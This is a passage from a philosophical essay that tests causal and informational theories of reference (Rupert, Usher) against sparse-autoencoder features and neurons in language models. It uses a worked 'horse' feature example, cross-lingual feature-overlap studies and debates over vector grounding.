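Under Usher's symbol condition, the algebra feature is the best sign of mathematics. But algebra is what best triggers that feature, so no feature represents mathematics under his two conditions together. This is a general risk for broad concepts, because a reliable detector of one part is also a reliable sign of the whole. F1 gives the more natural result here, but it works less well for labelling the mathematics feature, because "mathematics other than algebra" scores 0.96. If the only candidates are mathematics and algebra, Rupert's comparison makes the feature refer to mathematics and counts its failure to fire on algebra as a miss.

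A larger autoencoder may also split one feature into several narrower ones, each covering only part of the concept. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) similarly found that information about each grammatical category, such as nouns or verbs, was spread across a group of features, and measured how many of them it took to cover 95 percent of the words in a category. When the information is spread out like this, it may not be useful to ask which single feature is best.

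The best feature for a concept can also change from one training run to the next. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports one comparison with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million pieces of text. Only 2 percent of the features of an autoencoder trained on 5 million pieces closely matched a reference feature, rising to 29 percent with 50 million. Yet the best single feature for a given concept performed about as well in the smaller runs as in the reference. Finding a good detector in each autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the network itself has one representation with that content.

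Neurons avoid this problem because they belong to the network rather than to a second model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected single neurons as detectors of harmful text without further training. These neurons generally detected it better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How many jobs a neuron has

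Labelling procedures usually give each feature one description, and Rupert's and Usher's theories usually give each representation one referent. Both the procedures and the theories would mislead us if most neurons had several unrelated roles. Many researchers thought until recently that most neurons did, and this was a main reason for training sparse autoencoders.

Several studies from late 2026 suggest that the single-label assumption is more accurate than people usually think. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues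 (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single or clearly dominant function, although some have several. Descriptions of these neurons predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether they would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is an easy test for a broad label.

Precision and recall depend on how much we count as one job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step follows understandably from the one before, but the resulting label is a disjunction. Cammarata thinks that whether we call this one thing matters little for interpretability, but it matters a good deal for a theory of reference, because we have to know whether "do it yourself" belongs to the neuron's extension or is a mistake.

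The count also depends on how far we look beyond a neuron's strongest activations. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Tigges and colleagues give a reason to concentrate on strong activations. In their model, removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they examined raised the error in predicting text by only 2.9 percent. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 models. Gemma 3 models had to keep 21.5 to 37.9 percent of their neurons, so weaker activations matter more there. The reply doesn't count jobs, but its results make the one-job estimate harder to extend to other models.

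Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John.

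The neuron has two unrelated triggers but a single effect. Rupert and Usher look for the referent among the causes of *t*, so the candidates are still one topic, the other, or both. The finding is therefore better evidence for a single label for what a neuron does than for a single referent by either statistical criterion.

### Causes, thresholds and the meaning of an error

Rupert counts the occasions on which a *K* caused *t*, while most labelling scores count the occasions on which a *K* was present. If a feature responded to song lyrics, and "don't stop" occurred mostly in songs, that phrase might have a high P(*t*|*K*) without helping to activate the feature. Deleting the phrase would reveal this, because the feature would still fire. Procedures that remove words from activating texts are therefore closer to Rupert's counterfactual test of causation than these scores are.

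Other interventions test a feature's effects. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* describes a method that gives a model an empty image, artificially turns on one visual feature and asks the model what it "sees". Under both theories, what a representation refers to depends on what can cause it, so the model's answer is at most indirect evidence of what the feature refers to.

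The theories also assume that *t* either occurs or doesn't. A feature's activation is a matter of degree, and researchers have to decide how much of it counts as firing. In a common type of autoencoder, the designers fix a number *k*, and at most the *k* features with the highest scores can be active at once. A feature may then fall silent only because others have overtaken it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this type of feature survives a paraphrase:

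sensitivity = average, over texts *x* that activate the feature, of P(feature active on a paraphrase of *x*)

Like the sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measure, this is a world-to-head rate, where *K* is "texts with the same meaning as one that activates the feature". For rare features, the rate averaged 0.645 when *k* was 32 and 0.497 when *k* was 128. A larger *k* lets more features activate, but many of them are so close to the cut-off that rewording the text deactivates them. Some rare features may respond to the wording itself, in which case they should stop activating when it changes. Even so, the rates that Rupert and Usher compare would here depend partly on *k*, which an engineer chose.

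The same mismatch can also count against either the label or the feature. Suppose a feature labelled "horse" fires on a description of a cow. In a labelling test, this is evidence against the label, and the researcher may replace it with "horses and some cattle". On Rupert's or Usher's theory, if the feature does refer to horses, the label is correct and the feature has misrepresented the cow. F1 and the other scores measure only how well the label and the feature agree, so they can't be used to tell which one is wrong when they disagree.

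## Words, topics and things as candidates for a language model's features

Most features that researchers label are in language models, many of which were trained only on text. A feature labeled "horse" may therefore have responded only to writing. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, treat it as an open question whether language models represent things in the world or only how words are used in sentences.

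The "horse" feature has at least three candidate referents. It might refer to the string "horse" wherever it occurs, to a topic (passages about horses, whatever words they use), or to horses themselves.

### The string and the topic

Suppose we test the feature on 10,000 passages, of which 200 are about horses. Of these, 120 contain the string "horse", and the feature is active in 114 of them. The other 80 use words such as "mare" and "stallion", and the feature is active in 66. Another 30 passages contain the string only in idioms, such as "dark horse", and the feature is active in 6. It is active in no other passages.

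| Candidate | Passages | Active | World-to-head rate | Head-to-world rate | Average mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The string "horse" | 150 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Passages about horses | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Passages about horses that contain the string | 120 | 114 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

The topic does better than the string on all three measures. It also has the higher pointwise score, 5.60 bits against 5.43, so Rupert's comparison and Usher's item condition both select the topic if these two are the only candidates. The criteria can therefore select an abstract property of a text over a pattern in its letters.

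Both criteria favour the nearest cause in a chain, but the string is not a nearer cause than the topic, because both are descriptions of the same passage. The string also does not screen off the topic, since among passages that contain the string, the feature is active in 95 percent of those about horses and only 20 percent of the rest. Choosing between string and topic is therefore a case of the disjunction problem, which the criteria handle better than the distality problem.

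The theories still don't handle the topic of horses very well. The "horse" feature is active in 95% of passages that are about horses and also contain the string "horse", so Usher's item condition ranks this narrower class above the topic, just as it ranked adult horses above horses. The topic may also fail his symbol condition, as mathematics did when a separate feature detected algebra, because a feature that is active only in passages about show jumping would be a better sign of the topic than the "horse" feature is.

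The result also depends on the collection of texts. Suppose that in a different collection, 160 of the 200 passages about horses contain the string, and no passage uses it in an idiom. If the feature responds to each type of passage as before, it is active in 152 of the 160 and 33 of the other 40. The topic's rate is then 185/200, or 0.925, and the string's is 152/160, or 0.95, so the string wins.

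Usher would measure the probabilities in a neutral context, but it isn't clear which collection of text is neutral. The training text is an obvious choice because it shaped the feature. But users may write about different things, and an experimenter might prefer equal numbers of idioms and literal uses. Usher's assumption that contexts balance doesn't help us choose between these collections, and the choice can change what the feature refers to.

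### How the input screens off the horse

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. (This engineering term is unrelated to the philosophers' verb "to token".) A horse can affect the "horse" feature only by affecting which tokens the model receives. For example, a horse wins a race, a reporter watches and writes about it, and the report becomes part of the model's input.

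The network's calculation is deterministic, so the same input to the same trained network always produces the same activations. Chatbots vary their answers because they choose output words partly at random, after the network has calculated how likely each word is. If *x* is the complete token input, then

P(*t*|*x*, and a horse helped to cause *x*) = P(*t*|*x*),

and this probability is always 0 or 1. The input therefore screens off the horse, the reporter and everything else upstream, so by the theorem about the nearest cause, horses can't have a higher world-to-head rate than the inputs that activate the feature. Those inputs, taken together, have a rate of 1.00 in both directions. Their average mutual information with the feature is 0.13 bits, the most that any candidate could have.

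Calling this list artificial doesn't help, just as it didn't with the several views of a horse, because each input on the list also has a world-to-head rate of 1.00 alone. The network's state one step before the feature is also a single candidate that does as well as the whole list.

Suppose a reporter writes a true account of a horse race, and a novelist who has never encountered a horse writes the same words by chance. The feature responds identically to both texts, so no measurement of its activity could show that it was sensitive to the horse and not just to the words.

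A retinal image screens off a horse in the same way, so the problem is not specific to text. Some models take images as well as text, and some of their features respond to both, but the pixels then screen off the horse just as the tokens did. On these theories, language models are in the same position as animals in this respect, although a much longer chain connects them with horses.

### Which encounters with horses to count

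Usher's theory uses the probability that the feature is active if a horse is present. Taken literally, this gives horses no mutual information with the feature, because a horse standing next to the computer doesn't change the model's input. To make horses a serious candidate, we have to replace "a horse is present" with something like "a horse helped to cause this passage".

We have to change Rupert's success rate in the same way, and then decide which passages horses helped to cause. When Rupert estimated that horses cause only 5 percent of his own tokenings of "horse", he counted conversations about horses among the other causes. If we count causes the same way for a text model, no horse has ever caused it to token anything, so its success rate for horses is 0 by Rupert's stipulation.

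Suppose we do count effects that pass through writers. Of the 200 passages about horses, particular horses contributed to 150, such as race reports and vets' notes. The other 50 are stories about invented horses and textbook statements that would have been the same without any one horse. Particular horses also contributed to 350 passages about other things, such as a rider's stay in hospital. The feature is active in 138 of the 150 passages about horses and in none of the 350 about other things.

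| Passages that count as encounters with horses | Number | Active | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because text about horses is not an encounter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Those about horses to which a particular horse contributed | 150 | 138 | 0.92 |
| All those to which a particular horse contributed | 500 | 138 | 0.28 |
| All those that depended on horses' part in human history | 10,000 | 186 | 0.02 |

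Horses would score higher than the topic if we used the rate of 0.92. But that rate excludes the passage about the rider's stay in hospital because of its subject. Rupert's denominator includes every occasion on which a horse causes any symbol, and every passage activates some feature, so 0.28 is closer to his definition.

The lowest rate raises the objection about hearts again. People farmed, travelled and fought with horses for thousands of years, and without horses most modern writers would probably never have been born. If Rupert's counterfactual test counts this kind of dependence, horses contributed to nearly every passage, and their success rate is just the feature's overall frequency. Rupert replied to the objection about hearts that a cause of everything has a low rate for any one symbol. By the same reasoning, horses have a low rate for the feature that ought to refer to them.

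The problem is even clearer for a feature labeled "people". People play a part in all text, as the heart does in all thought. They wrote all 10,000 passages, so their success rate for that feature can't exceed its overall frequency.

Rupert's criterion can still select horses if every competing natural kind has a lower rate, so the result depends on which kinds are on his list. Topics seem not to qualify, because we identify them by what passages are about, and the list comes from sciences that don't use the notion of aboutness. One could instead define a topic statistically, as a group of words that tend to occur together. Strings are better candidates, since researchers who study word frequencies can ignore meaning, although it is doubtful that any science needs the particular string "horse" as a kind.

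If strings count as candidates but topics don't, the feature refers to the string, which has a success rate of 0.80, compared with 0.28 for horses. If both count, the feature refers to the topic, which has a higher success rate than the string. If neither counts, the only candidates are natural kinds, and some of these may have a higher success rate than horses. Suppose an outbreak of equine influenza led to ten of the passages, all about horses, and the feature was active in all ten. The virus is a genuine biological kind with a success rate of 1.00, so the feature would refer to the virus.

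### Features that respond across languages and drawings

Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence about strings and topics. Serbian is especially useful because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without changing the words. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) compared the features that 30 Serbian sentences activated in each alphabet, using five Gemma models of different sizes. The two versions of a sentence share no tokens.

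The measure was the intersection over union of the two sets of active features. It averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in two alphabets and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in two alphabets. When both the alphabet and the wording changed, it was 0.47. In the largest model, the gap between identical and unrelated sentences was wider, at 0.65 against 0.21.

A larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. A language model wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected. The study recorded which features were active at the last token of each sentence in every layer of Gemma-3-27B. A layer is one of the successive stages of the network's calculation.

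| Texts compared | Average overlap of active features |
|---|---|
| The same Serbian sentence in two alphabets | 0.73 |
| An English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| The same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it | 0.39 |
| An English sentence and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share almost nothing except their meaning, so the difference between overlaps of 0.39 and 0.13 is good evidence that many features don't depend on particular strings. However, Anthropic reported in a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where it publishes interpretability research, that overlap also rises with text length, possibly because of stray activations unrelated to meaning. Karne's unrelated sentences were nearly the same length as the ones they replaced, so length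 is a less likely explanation of the difference.

The overlap describes sets of features and doesn't establish what any one of them responds to. Karne therefore selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content, such as "political leaders". The study then measured how often each feature failed to activate on other versions of the same sentence:

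| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 (%) | Missed at layer 53 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Russian original | 16.6 | 15.4 |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8 | 25.6 |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3 | 34.6 |

For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. The selection favoured English and Russian, so the gap between them and Serbian may be too large, but it favoured neither Serbian alphabet over the other. Karne suggests that the model handles Serbian Cyrillic worst because that form is rarest in its training text. English is the main language of about 40 to 45 percent of web pages, and Serbian of less than 0.3 percent.

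A miss rate is 1 minus a world-to-head rate, so at layer 53 the features' average world-to-head rate is about 0.93 for English paraphrases and 0.65 for Serbian Cyrillic. For a typical feature of this kind, the rate is higher for the topic in English than for the topic in all languages, so Usher's item condition would favour the topic in English. The rate for the topic in all languages also depends on the choice of neutral collection. It would be about 0.79 with equal amounts of English and Serbian Cyrillic, but close to 0.93 with the proportions found on the web.

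Some features also respond to pictures made of text. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the eyes of a face drawn with keyboard characters, and to the eyes in SVG code, a format that describes a drawing as a list of shapes. An "@" activated the feature only if enough of the face came before it to make it look like an eye. When they moved the eyes ahead of the rest of the face in the text, the activation disappeared.

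The same "@" activates the feature in one context and not in another, which is strong evidence that the feature doesn't refer to the string. The behavior of a feature for mouths looks more like a mistake. When Tarng and colleagues moved the lines of code that drew a dog's mouth, the feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar. This response was an error if the feature refers to mouths, but correct if it refers to mouth-like shapes near eyes, and the feature may well have a higher success rate under the second description.

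None of these experiments separates topics from things. Translating a sentence changes its tokens but keeps both its topic and whatever it describes in the world. The drawn faces activated the feature even though they didn't depict any particular pair of real eyes. An experiment could compare true reports about horses with invented stories about them, but any difference in the feature's response would have to come from a difference in the text.

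### Whether the features refer to the world

Many philosophers think that an indirect connection with the world is enough for reference. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that cats cause text about cats, which causes activations in the model, so causal theories don't rule out reference to cats. They also point to probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to predict something about the world from a model's activations alone. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about what it predicts.

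This establishes less under Usher's theory, which Goldstein and Levinstein cite as an example of an informational theory, because the same activations carry at least as much information about the text as about cats. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest allowing more types of causal connection. For example, a barometer's reading represents a storm although neither causes the other, since falling pressure causes both. But Usher couldn't accept this, because he requires the referent to be able to cause the representation.

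In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the vectors inside a language model, which are lists of numbers, could be about anything outside language. They compare the model with people who have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because testimony connects them with others who have. The comparison is a good reply to the view that reference requires direct contact, but it doesn't help BT1. A person who learns about uranium from others probably intends to refer to whatever those others refer to, and BT1 doesn't cover symbols whose reference depends on such intentions.

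The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), requires two things for a state to refer to something in the world. The state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The relation doesn't have to be the strongest one, so a state can refer to horses even if the input screens them off. The history of selection, rather than the strength of the relation, has to single out horses.

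Predicting the next token doesn't obviously do this, because a model can succeed at it by tracking text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training that rewards helpful and accurate answers. In a common method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If a "horse" feature survives this training because it helps the model give true answers about horses, on their view it can refer to horses.

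The distality problem can return here. The training responds directly to the raters' approval and only indirectly to the facts. If most raters wrongly believed that horses never lie down to sleep, the training would reward a model for repeating the mistake. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects along these lines that the model's history of selection "borrows its world-connection from human raters". Borrowing alone seems a weak objection, since children also learn from their teachers' approval. But it leaves open whether the training selected the feature to track horses or what raters believe about horses, and a defender has to explain why the answer is horses.

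Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, especially in board games. In a 2022 experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, a model learned Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers used probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When they edited those activations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

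This is impressive evidence that the model used a representation of the board. But the list of moves determines the position, so the position is a more abstract description of the input, like the topic of a passage. A horse is different, because the same words can occur whether or not the horse exists. The Othello result is therefore evidence that a model's representations can refer to structure that the text determines, but much weaker evidence that they can refer to things beyond the text.

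Others have argued from similarities between models. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, from 2024, holds that large models come to organise their inputs in similar ways because they all approximate the same reality. Its supporters test whether two models represent the same inputs as similar to each other. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that such a match between models can't solve the disjunction problem, and so can't determine what a state represents. They add that much of the reported match disappeared when a 2026 follow-up corrected for chance similarities, which increase as models grow.

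Landau and Keren's argument applies equally to the overlap between features in different languages. The overlap shows that the features have something in common, but it doesn't show what they refer to. The argument applies less well to Rupert's and Usher's theories, which don't treat every correlated cause as a referent and can often exclude the causes of errors. Landau and Keren recommend looking at what later parts of the network do with a state. If the "horse" feature made words like "saddle" and "stable" more likely in the model's output, that would help to rule out the string "horse" as its referent. It might not show whether the feature refers to the topic or the animal, because a model that tracked either would need to predict the same words.

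A more sceptical view is that the feature, like sunburn, may not represent anything, however strong its statistical ties. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, is interested in states whose use depends on what they are about, and whose failures count as failures for the system itself, not only for an observer. Meeting Rupert's or Usher's criterion doesn't show that a state is of this kind.

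All three candidates could also be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that language models might divide up the world in ways that don't match human concepts, because their training is so unlike human learning. The "horse" feature might, for instance, track a mixture of contexts that helps predict text but has no name in English. Its response to 6 of the idioms and its inactivity in 20 of the passages about horses might then be correct, and would look like errors only because researchers had labelled the feature "horse".
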